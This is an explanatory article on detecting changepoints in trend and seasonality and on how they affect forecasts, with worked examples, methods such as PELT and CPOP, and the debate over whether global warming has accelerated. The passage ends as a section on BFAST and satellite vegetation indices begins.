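# Changepoints in trend and seasonality: how they are detected and how they affect forecasts

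## What a changepoint is and what it does to a forecast

A time series is a list of measurements of one quantity in order of time, such as a shop's daily sales, a country's monthly unemployment rate or a place's average yearly temperature. A changepoint is a date at which the series abruptly starts to behave differently, so that a description that fitted the earlier data no longer fits the later data. Statisticians say "changepoint", while econometricians tend to say "structural break" or "break-point". Boldea and Hall (2025) treat the terms as interchangeable in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*.

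Changepoints matter to forecasters because nearly every forecasting method projects a past pattern into the future. If the pattern changed in March, a model fitted in June to two years of data mostly describes the old pattern. Forecasters can find the date of the change and allow for it, but a recent change may leave little data from which to learn the new pattern, and random variation can look like a change.

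### The parts of a series

A trend is a long-term rise or fall. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats with a fixed and known period, such as a day, a week or a year. Noise is whatever the trend and the seasonality leave unexplained. The additive model puts them together:

y(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + noise(t)

Here y(t) is the value of the series at time t. Some versions have more terms. For example, *Forecasting at Scale* (Taylor and Letham, 2017), which introduced Facebook's forecasting software Prophet, adds one for holidays because they fall on irregular dates.

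The additive form suits a café that sells 50 extra coffees every Saturday, whether it sells 200 or 400 on an ordinary day. If the Saturday extra grows along with the business, the multiplicative form fits better. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos point out in *6.1 Time series components*, a section of their online OTexts textbook, that taking logarithms turns the multiplicative form into an additive one. Taking logarithms can also prevent false changepoints. A series that grows by 5% a year curves upward on the ordinary scale, and a method that looks for bends in a straight line may well report several, but on the log scale the same series is a straight line.

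### Changes of level, slope and season

Suppose a bakery loses a supermarket customer that bought 300 loaves a day. Its daily sales drop by 300 loaves overnight, then keep growing at the same rate as before. This is a level shift, a lasting jump that leaves the slope of the trend unchanged.

After a slope change, the series grows at a different rate, without a jump. For example, a streaming service that has gained subscribers quickly for years may gain them more slowly once a rival opens. Nothing looks unusual on the day of the change, and the difference shows only as it accumulates, so slope changes are harder to notice than level shifts large enough to matter.

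A seasonality changepoint alters the repeating pattern. For example, a shop might start opening on Sundays and sell 120 items that day, while its sales on each of the other six days fall by 20 because some customers now come on Sunday instead. The weekly total and the trend stay the same, but the weekly pattern changes.

Forecasters call a single odd day an outlier, not a changepoint, if the series then returns to its old course. A temporary disruption, such as a lockdown, falls between the two. In the simplest case, it is one level shift down and another back up.

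### A line that can bend

The plainest model of a trend is a straight line, which software fits by regression on time:

y(t) = b0 + b1·t + noise

The number b0 is the starting level and b1 is the growth per period. Least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the two values that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

To let the line bend at a date c, the forecaster adds a second regressor, the hinge term. It is zero before c and counts the time since c afterwards, so it equals max(0, t − c). The model becomes

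y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·max(0, t − c) + noise

The slope is b1 before c and b1 + b2 after it, so b2 is the size of the slope change. The hinge term is zero at c, so the two line segments meet there and the trend does not jump. A level shift needs a step regressor instead, which is 0 before the date of the shift and 1 from then on.

The textbook section *5.8 Nonlinear regression* models the winning times of the Boston marathon since 1897. The times fall erratically until about 1940, then almost in a straight line, and flatten out after the 1980s. A single line fits them badly. Adding hinge terms so the line can bend at 1940 and 1980 gives a better fit and a sensible-looking forecast. But Hyndman and Athanasopoulos chose the two years by eye, and they warn that doing so can lead to overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of past data and forecasts worse as a result. The last bend affects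 the forecast most and has the least data to support it, and they note that moving it by only five years produces very different forecasts.

For a repeating pattern the usual regressors are Fourier terms, pairs of sine and cosine waves. If the pattern repeats every m periods, the seasonal part is

seasonality(t) = sum over k = 1 to K of [ a_k·sin(2πkt/m) + b_k·cos(2πkt/m) ]

The first pair completes one wave per cycle, the second pair two waves, and so on. The regression estimates the coefficients a_k and b_k, which set the height and timing of each wave. A small K gives a smooth pattern, and a larger K allows sharper features. For daily data with a yearly cycle, ten pairs need 20 coefficients, whereas a separate effect for each day of the year would need 364.

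Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's *9.5 Dynamic harmonic regression* (OTexts) models monthly Australian spending on eating out with one to six pairs of Fourier terms. Five pairs give the best score on a measure that weighs fit against the number of coefficients. On their own, these terms assume that the seasonal pattern stays fixed, which Hyndman and Athanasopoulos consider a minor drawback except in long series, because seasonality is usually very stable. Where the pattern does change, the forecaster can add a second set of Fourier terms that, like the hinge term, is zero before the changepoint.

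### Penalties

Least squares does not penalize extra bends. Adding a hinge term either lowers the sum of squared errors on past data or leaves it unchanged, even if the series has no changepoint. A model with a hinge at every date would pass through every point, fitting the noise as well as any real trend.

A penalty is an amount that the fitting procedure adds to the sum of squared errors. It may be fixed for each changepoint, so that a new changepoint enters the model only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than that amount, or it may grow with the size of each change. The lasso is a penalty of the second type. It grows with the absolute size of each coefficient and is useful because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

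Suppose that least squares alone would estimate one slope change at −6 and another, spurious one at 0.4, that the two do not interact, and that the lasso penalty moves each estimate towards zero by 1 unit. The −6 becomes −5 and the 0.4 becomes zero. A penalty on the squared coefficients would instead shrink both in proportion, say by half, to −3 and 0.2, so the spurious change would stay in the model. Prophet relies on a lasso-type penalty to remove most of the changes that its user allows at many candidate dates. The penalty also shrinks real changes. If the true slope change was −6, the forecast uses −5 instead.

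### How the error grows

A forecast normally extends only the last segment of a trend, however many changepoints came before it. *Using Predictor Variables*, a page in the documentation for SAS's statistical software, states that only the final trend and level continue into the forecast period. Prophet's central forecast likewise has a constant growth rate after the end of the data. The forecast trend therefore depends on whether the model has the last segment right.

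Suppose a series starts at zero and grows by 10 a day for 200 days, then by 4 a day for 50 days. It reaches 2,000 on day 200 and 2,200 on day 250, when the forecast is made. If the new rate continues, the value 30 days later will be 2,320. A forecaster who starts from 2,200 but still uses the slope of 10 will predict 2,500. The error grows by 6 a day and reaches 180 after 30 days.

A forecaster who fits a single straight line to all 250 days does worse than this one, who at least starts from the right level. The 50 most recent days lower the fitted slope only to 9.36, and the line is already 190 too high on the last day of data.

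| Days ahead | Old slope of 10, from the last value | One line through all 250 days | Hinge at day 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 196 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 244 | 0 |
| 30 | 180 | 351 | 0 |
| 90 | 540 | 673 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column come from leaving noise out of the example.

The error from a missed level shift does not grow in this way. If the bakery's model still has the old level, its forecast is 300 loaves too high tomorrow and 300 too high in three months. A level shift is also easier to correct for, because a forecast that starts from the latest observation already includes it. For the shop that began Sunday trading, the forecast is 120 too low every Sunday and 20 too high on each of the other six days. These errors add up to zero over a week, so a manager who checks only weekly totals will not see them. But the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), the average of the squared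 differences between forecasts and outcomes, is 2,400, the same as for a forecast that misses by about 49 every day.

Professional forecasters also miss slope changes. Jennifer Castle and David Hendry describe an example in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, kept predicting that productivity would return to its pre-2008 growth rate. Its successive five-year forecasts rose while actual productivity stayed flat, and their root mean squared forecast error was 3.63. A method that quickly re-estimates the growth rate from recent data would have reduced the error to 1.21, using only figures available at the time. Castle and Hendry add that the shift is obvious on a chart now but was unclear to forecasters then.

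### False and missed breaks

A forecaster can miss a real changepoint or report one that never happened. The examples so far are all missed changepoints, which cause systematic error, or bias. A false changepoint leads the forecaster to estimate the last segment from fewer data than were available. This makes the estimate more sensitive to noise, which statisticians call higher variance.

The difference can be large, because a slope estimated from fewer days is much less precise. Suppose the worked example has a single slope throughout, plus noise with a standard deviation of 50 a day. A line fitted to all 250 days then has a typical error of about 7 when extended 30 days ahead. If a forecaster wrongly sees a break at day 200 and fits the line to only the last 50 days, the typical error is about 28. With only the last 10 days, it is about 190.

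Ten days after a real fall in growth from 10 to 4, a forecaster who discards the old data and fits a new line does no better 30 days ahead than one who ignores the break. Fifty days after the break, the new line's error is 28, against 180 for the forecaster who ignores it. So a real break may not be worth acting on at first, which is an example of the trade-off between bias and variance.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, measured both harms by simulation, with 80 observations before a possible change of slope and noise that was small relative to most of the changes. A broken trend needed only one observation after a large change to beat the alternatives, and two after a moderate change. When there was no change, adding a broken trend made the forecasts slightly worse. The harm was greatest when the trend was estimated from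 one observation, and some remained after four. When noise is this low, a forecaster can therefore act within a couple of periods, whereas the noisy series above needs weeks.

### Three ways to use a detected break

The forecaster can keep all the data and add the break to the model, using a hinge term for a slope change, a step for a level shift or extra Fourier terms for a new seasonal pattern. SAS recommends this where other features of the series, such as its seasonality, are stable across the change, because the model can then estimate those from the whole history and the trend from the recent part alone. A hinge also makes the new trend line start where the old one ended, so the earlier data help to estimate the level. This reduces the typical error in the ten-day case from about 190 to about 107, but only if the series did not jump at the changepoint.

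Dropping the data before the break is simpler, and any ordinary method will run on what remains. SAS prefers this to adding terms when the trend is the only pattern of interest. The textbook section *12.8 Forecasting very long time series* suggests something similar for anyone who needs only the next few values, which is to throw away the earliest observations and fit the rest. Doing so also discards everything else the old data contained. Fifty days of sales, for example, are too few to estimate how December differs from the rest of the year.

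The remaining option is to adjust the data before the break as if the new regime had always held. The bakery would subtract 300 from every day before the supermarket left, then fit its usual model to the whole series with the weekly and yearly patterns intact. For a slope change, the correction has to grow with distance from the break. In the worked example, the forecaster adds 6 for each day before day 200, so day 100 rises from 1,000 to 1,600 and the entire history climbs at 4 a day. Any error in the estimated size of the break carries over into the adjusted data, and the forecasting model does not account for it.

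Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, describe a similar case involving temporary disruptions, in which the forecaster replaces the disrupted values with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. They warn that, for the same reason, the resulting uncertainty ranges are too narrow.

A forecaster can also avoid detection altogether by using a model that adapts quickly and gives little weight to the distant past. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar point out that such models need time to adjust after a disturbance and can end up "chasing noise". This means they make small versions of both mistakes all the time.

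### Looking back, and watching as data arrive

Most methods that forecasters use rely on offline detection, which searches a complete record to determine whether a change occurred, when it happened and how certain that date is. These methods are weakest near the end of the record. The standard econometric tests that Boldea and Hall review usually require each segment to contain at least 15% of the sample. In a series of 250 days that is 38 days, so such a test cannot place a break in the last five weeks, where a forecaster would most like to detect one.

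Online detection decides after each new value arrives whether to raise an alarm. *gridcp* (2026), which describes a software package for online detection, defines the detection delay as the number of observations between the change and the alarm. Researchers often express the frequency of false alarms as the average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm. Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay but also shortens the run length, so false alarms become more frequent. The classic compromise is the CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total of deviations in one direction and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so many small deviations can trigger an alarm just as one large deviation can.

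A forecaster can rerun an offline method each time a new value arrives. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) rejects this for fast streams of sensor data because each rerun takes longer than the gap between observations. For a monthly or daily series, the computing time hardly matters, but a delay in detecting the change does, because every forecast uses the old slope until then.

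Castle and colleagues' procedure uses successive forecast errors to identify the type of change. A single large error could come from an outlier, a level shift or a slope change, so the forecaster neutralises that observation, keeps the old trend and waits for the next one. After an outlier, the next error is small. After a level shift, it is about as large as the first, and after a slope change, it is larger and has the same sign. In their simulations, a slope change four times the size of the noise produced a significant error at the first observation more than 90% of the time, while a change twice the size of the noise took two observations.

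Castle and colleagues then applied the procedure to UK consumer prices. In November 2021 the Bank of England had forecast inflation of 3.4% for the end of 2022, but it was 9.2%. Using data up to April 2022 and a new bend that they chose from two observations and estimated from one, they forecast the price level to September 2023 with a typical error of 0.47%, following inflation over its peak and part of the way down. They made this forecast in retrospect, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of model. The method also depends on there being no further break, and one occurred in October 2023.

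## Global temperature: searching a record for a change in slope

The Earth's surface has warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s. 2023 and 2024 were the hottest years on record, and climate scientists have since argued over whether the trend has steepened or natural fluctuations raised a few years above an unchanged trend. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four temperature records for a recent slope change and found none that they could tell apart from noise. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026), Foster and Rahmstorf applied the same test after subtracting the estimated effects of volcanoes, the sun and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises the global average for a year or so. They found a slope change in 2013 or 2014 in every record they used.

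Six numbers are enough to show how an exact search for changepoints works.

### A cost for each segment and a price for each break

The series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 can illustrate a search for changes in level only. The usual measure of a segment's fit is its squared error, the sum of squared distances between its values and their mean. If all six values form one segment, the mean is 3, every value lies 2 away from it, and the squared error is 6 × 4 = 24. If a changepoint follows the third value, every value equals its segment's mean and the squared error is 0. The method adds a penalty β for each changepoint, so the total is 24 without the changepoint and β with it. It reports the changepoint when β is below 24.

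For a longer series, the method looks for the set of changepoints that minimises the sum of the segment costs plus β times the number of changepoints. There are usually too many sets to try them all. A changepoint may or may not fall in each gap between neighbouring values, so there are 32 possible sets for six values and about 10^52 for the 174 annual temperatures from 1850 to 2023.

Dynamic programming avoids this by solving the problem for the first value alone, then for the first two, and so on, reusing the earlier answers each time. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, start from this recursion:

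F(t) = min over s < t of [ F(s) + C(s+1..t) + β ], with F(0) = −β

F(t) is the lowest total for the first t values, s is the position of the last changepoint before t, and C(s+1..t) is the cost of the segment that follows it. Setting F(0) to −β cancels the penalty for the opening segment, which has no changepoint before it. The recursion works because the cost of the last segment does not depend on how the earlier data were divided. With β = 10, the six values give the following totals.

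| t | Value | Total with no break | Lowest total with a break | F(t) | Last changepoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 | after 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.2 | 10 | 10 | after 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 24 | 10 | 10 | after 3 |

Reading the rows backwards gives the changepoints. The last row has a changepoint after the third value, and the row for t = 3 has none, so the series has one break.

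A larger penalty also makes the search detect the break later. With β = 10, it detects the break after a single 5. With β = 15 it takes two 5s, and with β = 20 it takes all three.

For each new value, the plain recursion checks every earlier position as a possible last changepoint, so doubling the length of the series quadruples the work. Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), drops positions it no longer needs to check. With squared-error costs, it drops s once F(s) + C(s+1..t) is at least as large as F(t), because a last changepoint at t will then give a total no higher than one at s, whatever values come next. In the example, s = 0 (no changepoint) stays at t = 5, because −10 + 19.2 = 9.2 is below 10. At t = 6 the sum is 14, so PELT drops s = 0. It has already dropped positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, so a seventh value would need only two checks, at positions 3 and 6.

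Pruning never changes the answer, and with it computing time grows in proportion to the length of the series if new changepoints keep appearing. In a long series without changepoints, pruning removes little, and computing time can still grow with the square of the length. Binary segmentation, an older and usually faster method, finds the best single break, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. It can miss the best overall solution because it never reconsiders an early split.

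### Tests for a break

Economists were testing for breaks long before they had these algorithms. In 1960 Gregory Chow proposed a test for a date that the researcher names in advance. The researcher fits one model to the whole series, with a sum of squared errors S0, and then a separate model on each side of the date, with sums S1 and S2. If each model has k coefficients and the series has n values, the test statistic is

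F = [ (S0 − S1 − S2) / k ] / [ (S1 + S2) / (n − 2k) ]

The numerator measures how much the break improves the fit, and the denominator measures the noise that remains. For the values 1, 2, 0, 5, 6, 4 and a break after the third, S0 is 28 and S1 and S2 are both 2, so F is 24. If the level were constant, F would exceed 7.7 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects a constant level.

Chow's test is suitable when the date comes from outside the data, such as the date a new head of the central bank takes office. Even then, Boldea and Hall caution, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. If the date is unknown, researchers can use the sup-F test, which takes the largest F across all dates that leave enough data on both sides. By chance alone, this maximum tends to be larger than F at a single date chosen in advance, so the sup-F test needs a higher threshold than Chow's. A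 researcher who picks the date from a chart has also searched the data, so Chow's threshold is too low in that case.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the sup-F test to several breaks in 1998. Their procedure first tests for no breaks against some number up to a maximum, usually five. If that test rejects, the procedure tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops at the first test that does not reject. Dynamic programming finds the best dates for each number of breaks. Each extra test adds a chance of finding a false break, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of five tests to keep the overall risk at 5%. They also recommend taking thresholds from a bootstrap, because the published ones assume that the variability of the data stays constant, which is not true of most economic series. The bootstrap builds many artificial series without breaks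 from the model's errors and records how large the statistic gets.

However long the record is, the estimated date of a break can still be off by a few periods. With more data, that error shrinks toward zero only as a fraction of the sample length.

### Lines that have to join

Global average temperature is unlikely to jump from one year to the next and stay at the new level, so a realistic trend consists of straight lines that meet at each changepoint. The recursion no longer applies when the lines must meet.

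Suppose the best line for the data up to 1970 ends at 0.00 °C, and the best line for the data after 1970 starts at 0.10 °C. A joined trend needs a single value for 1970, perhaps 0.04 °C, which is best for neither side alone. The recursion doesn't account for this shared value. F(1970) is only the cost of the best fit to the earlier data, so adding the cost of the later segment to it no longer gives the right total.

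Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford (2017), in *Detecting changes in slope with an L_0 penalty*, repaired the recursion by keeping track of that value. In their method, CPOP, the single number F(t) becomes a function f_t(φ), the lowest total for the first t values if the trend passes through φ at time t:

f_t(φ) = min over s and φ′ of [ f_s(φ′) + C(s+1..t, φ′, φ) + β ]

The cost C now refers to a straight line from φ′ at time s to φ at time t. Once the date and height of the last changepoint are fixed, the data on either side can again be fitted separately. For any set of changepoints, the total cost is a quadratic in φ, so the computer needs to store only three numbers per set. The number of sets would double with every observation, but CPOP discards any set whose quadratic is not the lowest at any value of φ. In simulations with 1,000 observations, fewer than 20 sets remained on average.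 Analysing a series of 10,000 observations took minutes.

Simpler methods detect slope changes poorly. Taking the difference between successive values turns a slope change into a level shift, which PELT can detect. But Fearnhead and Grose (2022) give an example in *cpop* where changes that are easy to see in the original data almost disappear in the differences. Binary segmentation also fails, because its first split often lands halfway between two real changes.

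A lasso penalty makes the computation easy but finds too many changes, because it penalizes one slope change of 6 as much as three successive changes of 2. In one of Maidstone and colleagues' simulations with seven true changes, the lasso method found 16 on average in 1,408 observations and 29 in 5,632. CPOP found the right number in over 99% of these simpler cases. In a harder test with many small changes, more than 40% of the lasso's changepoints were false, yet its estimate of the trend was the most accurate. A forecaster may care more about the trend than the dates of its changes, and LinkedIn's forecasting software, Silverkite, uses a lasso to find changepoints.

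### The penalty and correlated noise

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the most common way to set β. Its penalty is ln n for each parameter that a changepoint adds, where n is the number of observations. A level shift or a bend adds two parameters, the date and the new level or slope, so β is 2 ln n, which is 3.6 for six observations and 10.3 for 174. The older Akaike criterion has a penalty of 2 per parameter regardless of n, so β is 4.

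These figures assume that squared error is measured in units of the noise variance. Allowing a break in 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 reduces the total squared error by 24. If the forecaster knows from elsewhere that the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the reduction is still 24 in those units, which exceeds the BIC penalty of 3.6, so the break passes. If the standard deviation is 3, the reduction is 24/9 = 2.7, and the break fails. Underestimating the noise therefore produces false breaks.

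Autocorrelation, in which neighbouring errors resemble each other, can cause this problem. It occurs in temperature records because the oceans release heat slowly, so one warm year tends to follow another. The simplest model is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each year's error is φ times the previous year's plus new noise. (Here φ is a correlation, whereas in CPOP it is the height of the trend.) Maidstone and colleagues estimate the noise variance from second differences, the changes in the changes, which works well if the errors are independent. If φ is 0.5, second differences give only about 42% of the true variance, so the improvement in fit from each break, measured relative to the noise, is overstated by a factor of more than two. Runs of errors with the same sign can also look like a new level or slope.

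Fearnhead and Grose advise using a larger penalty if the noise has positive autocorrelation, and comparing the changepoints that a range of penalties produces. Beaulieu and colleagues instead include the autocorrelation in the model. To show why, they also fitted HadCRUT, the record kept by the UK's Met Office and Climatic Research Unit, with unjoined lines and independent errors. This gave changepoints in the 1970s, 2000 and 2012, the last an apparent surge. The residuals were strongly autocorrelated, which contradicted the assumption of independent errors.

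A statistician can thus explain the same wiggles with more changepoints or with more autocorrelation. *Changepoint Detection as Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) treats this as a choice between models that differ in their changepoints, trends, seasonal patterns and autocorrelation, and scores them by BIC. It searches among them by running a lasso repeatedly, adjusting the penalty at each date after every round so that real changes are shrunk less and spurious ones disappear. The procedure approximates the best model but is not guaranteed to find it. In the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, it found changepoints that line up with volcanic eruptions and El Niño events.

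For NASA's temperature record, Grantham and colleagues put the autocorrelation φ at about 0.53, which would make the uncertainty of a slope over a long segment about 1.8 times what it would be with independent errors. Beaulieu and colleagues estimate φ at 0.15 for the same record since 1970, which raises the uncertainty by only about 16%. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on the choice of years and trend model. Beaulieu and colleagues let φ change at each changepoint because earlier work had found lower autocorrelation after the 1960s.

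### No detectable surge by 2023

Beaulieu and colleagues used annual average global temperatures from HadCRUT, NASA, NOAA and Berkeley Earth. NASA's record starts in 1880, the others in 1850, and all four end in 2023. They fitted both joined and unjoined lines, using PELT to search for the lowest BIC. Fearnhead and Grose's argument implies that standard PELT is guaranteed to find the lowest BIC only for unjoined lines, but both kinds of fit lead to the same conclusions. Each record has one changepoint, between 1967 and 1973 with joined lines and in 1963 with unjoined ones. In the joined fits, the warming rate rises from 0.02–0.04 °C per decade before the changepoint to 0.17–0.20 °C per decade after it. Neither model has a changepoint after the 1970s.

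They then looked for a surge, using HadCRUT from 1970 onwards and trying every date except those in the first and last 10% of the period. The best candidate was 2012, with slopes of 0.0187 °C a year before and 0.0286 °C a year after, an increase of 53%. The difference of 0.0099 °C a year has a standard error of 0.0065, so it is about 1.53 standard errors from zero.

If the date of a change in slope is known in advance, the change must be at least 2.007 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. To find the threshold when the date is found by searching, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 series with a constant slope and the same noise as the real record, and took the largest statistic from each. Only 5% of these exceeded 3.108. The observed statistic was 1.53, so the change would not have been significant even if its date had been known in advance.

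By the same arithmetic, the slope after 2012 would have to reach 0.0187 + 3.108 × 0.0065, or about 0.039 °C a year, for a surge to be detectable. That is 107% above the earlier rate. If physical evidence had fixed the date in advance, an increase of about 70% would have been enough. Across all the records and start dates in the paper, a surge had to raise the warming rate by at least 55% to be detectable in 2024. For HadCRUT, the size needed depends on when the surge began and how much data follow it.

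| Surge begins | Increase needed with data to 2024 | Increase needed with data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |
| 2012 | 107% (data to 2023) | 40% |

For a surge that began in 2015 the figure was 133%, because so few years follow it. If the errors are independent, doubling the length of a segment cuts the standard error of its slope by a factor of nearly three, because the segment then has more observations and they cover a longer period. Beaulieu and colleagues' standard error for the slope difference falls from 0.0065 with 11 years after the break to 0.0025 with 28 years.

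They did find that 2023 was exceptional. When they fitted the joined model to data up to 2022 and forecast 2023, the actual temperature was above the 95% range in all four records. But one hot year could be an outlier. In the news item from UC Santa Cruz (2024), the team said that warming may have accelerated but that they could not yet detect it. There was a recent precedent for caution, since many people saw a "pause" in warming between about 1998 and 2012, and changepoint studies found no change in slope then either.

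### Taking out El Niño

Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the test with data to 2024 and again found no significant change in the unadjusted records. To reduce the noise, they then fitted a smooth curve to each record as a stand-in for long-term warming and regressed the remainder on three measured influences: volcanic particles in the upper atmosphere, sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, and sunspot numbers. The regression allowed each influence to act with a delay. They subtracted the estimated effects, fitted a new smooth curve to the adjusted data, and repeated the process until the estimates settled.

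In the adjusted data, the changepoint test showed a slope change with over 99% confidence in all five records (the four that Beaulieu and colleagues used, plus the European reanalysis ERA5). A separate test for a steady curve gave over 98% confidence. The adjustment lowers the temperature of 2024, an El Niño year, so the result does not come only from the heat of 2023 and 2024. Without those two years, however, only the NASA and NOAA records reach 95%.

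Foster and Rahmstorf acknowledge that they remove El Niño's influence imperfectly. In his reply, *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) objected that their tests ignore the uncertainty in this adjustment and treat the adjusted series as if it were observed. He also compared climate model runs over 2000–2012 and 2013–2025. Their average warming rate rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade, but individual runs varied so much that the rates for the two periods overlapped. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 study, also urged caution in Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

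Later work answers part of Lenssen's objection by estimating the trend and the natural influences in a single model. In *How not to detect warming acceleration*, Hausfather (2026) ran Foster and Rahmstorf's changepoint test on the average of six records through 2025. With no adjustment, the p-value was 0.06, meaning that a steady trend would produce a result at least this strong about 6% of the time. Across the individual records, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13. When he included El Niño, volcanoes and the sun in the same model, the p-value fell below 0.001. In *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, Vera-Valdés (2026) also estimated El Niño and solar effects jointly with the trend and found significant acceleration in all five records through 2025. These models still depend on a good measure of El Niño, but they do not treat its estimated effect as exact.

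Richard Allan, a climate scientist at the University of Reading, told the Science Media Centre that satellite and ocean measurements already show the Earth taking up heat at an increasing rate, with less year-to-year noise than the surface record. This makes an acceleration in warming more plausible, but a steady increase in heat uptake doesn't show when the acceleration began, so it doesn't justify using the lower threshold for a known changepoint. The evidence through 2025 favours an acceleration, although the unadjusted data alone fall just short of the usual standard.

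Hausfather criticized the test in a 2026 paper by Jin and Pu, although its conclusion that warming has accelerated is true. The paper reported warming of 0.40 °C per decade for 2011–2025, against 0.20 °C for 1971–2025. Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, chose the one with the strongest contrast, and apparently did not allow for this search in their test. They also did not require the two trend lines to join. The recent line starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which makes it steeper, and joined lines give a recent trend of 0.32 °C per decade. Hausfather applied their approach to 5,000 simulated records with constant warming and found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, whereas a sound test would find one in at most 5%.

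### A corner or a curve

A changepoint test can also report an abrupt change in data that change gradually. Vera-Valdés proves that if warming speeds up smoothly, a test for a break will, with enough data, reject a constant rate and report a date, even though nothing abrupt happened then. Similarly, the six-number method reports one shift in level in the steadily rising series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 whenever β is between 2.5 and 13.5, because two flat segments fit a rising line better than one flat segment does.

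He therefore tested for curvature directly, repeating the test as each month of data arrived and raising the threshold to allow for 432 overlapping tests. In one version, which uses t·log(t), a curve that bends upwards more gently than a quadratic, acceleration became detectable in mid-2023 in NOAA's record, in late 2023 in NASA's and in mid-2024 in ERA5. It was not detectable in HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth by the end of 2025. Those two records show significant acceleration in a single test on the full period, but not under the stricter threshold for repeated testing.

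A forecast depends on whether the trend has a corner or a curve, because the two shapes end with different slopes. In Foster and Rahmstorf's adjusted data, the quadratic gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, and the model with one changepoint gives 0.34 to 0.42 °C. A quadratic bends at a constant rate over the whole period, so it cannot steepen quickly at the end. Measuring the present slope has been harder than detecting an acceleration. In *The kinematics of global warming*, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026) compared these shapes with two more flexible methods on data to mid-2026. The average current rates were 0.28 °C per decade for the quadratic, 0.35 for the changepoint model, and 0.45 and 0.50 for the flexible methods. The flexible methods rely most on the latest years, so noise affects them more.

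### When the trend reaches 1.5 °C

Beaulieu and colleagues' estimates for HadCRUT show how a forecast changes when the trend has two slopes instead of one. Their single line from 1970 to 2023 rises by 0.0199 °C a year. Their two lines, which join in 2012, rise by 0.0187 °C a year before that date and 0.0286 °C a year after it. Foster and Rahmstorf measure warming since pre-industrial times by setting the 1991–2020 average to 0.88 °C. If both trends are set to have that average, extending them gives the following dates.

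| Trend fitted to 1970–2023 | Level in 2023 | Rate per decade | Reaches 1.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slope | 1.23 °C | 0.20 °C | about 2037 |
| Two slopes | 1.30 °C | 0.29 °C | about 2030 |

About four years of the seven-year gap arise because a single line fitted to a record that has steepened ends too low. The other three arise because the line also rises too slowly.

Foster and Rahmstorf's adjusted data have steeper recent slopes and give crossing dates of 2028 or 2029 for four records and 2026 for ERA5. Foster stressed in a comment on Lenssen's article that these dates hold only if warming continues at the past decade's pace, and are not predictions. Whether it does depends on why warming sped up. One leading explanation is that the air has become cleaner and contains fewer particles that reflect sunlight, a decline that cannot continue indefinitely.

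Extended to mid-2026, the single slope gives warming of about 1.29 °C and the two slopes give about 1.39 °C. Using newer data, Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés estimate the actual underlying level at 1.42 °C, averaged over five records. By this rough check, the two-slope forecast was much closer, even though its changepoint was far from significant when the data ended in 2023. A significance test limits false breaks, which is a different aim from minimising forecast error. Economists have compared the two aims on 130 US series.

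With the trend at 1.42 °C, the slope has little effect on when it reaches 1.5 °C. That would take four years at 0.20 °C per decade and less than two at 0.50 °C. The projected dates for 2 °C still differ widely. Starting from the same level, the old rate of 0.20 °C per decade gives a date around 2055, the changepoint model's 0.35 °C gives 2043, and the steepest flexible estimate gives 2038.

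## BFAST: separating breaks in trend from breaks in season

Beaulieu and colleagues searched annual average temperatures, which have no seasonal pattern. Researchers who follow vegetation by satellite usually keep the seasons in their data, because the yearly cycle of growth is part of what they want to measure. They usually measure greenness with the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI), which compares how much red and near-infrared light a surface reflects. Leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, so NDVI is around 0.8 over dense forest and much lower over bare soil.

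Fire or logging lowers the vegetation index within days, and the plants take years to recover, so the trend breaks. If spring growth starts a month later than it used to, the shape of the yearly cycle changes instead. These two kinds of change are easy to confuse.

Suppose the index over a grassland swings between 0.3 in winter and 0.7 in summer, until a drought lowers the summer peak to 0.5. The yearly average drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A model with a fixed seasonal pattern treats this as a level shift of −0.1. Its forecast has the right average, but it puts the next summer peak at 0.6 and winter low at 0.2, instead of 0.5 and 0.3.

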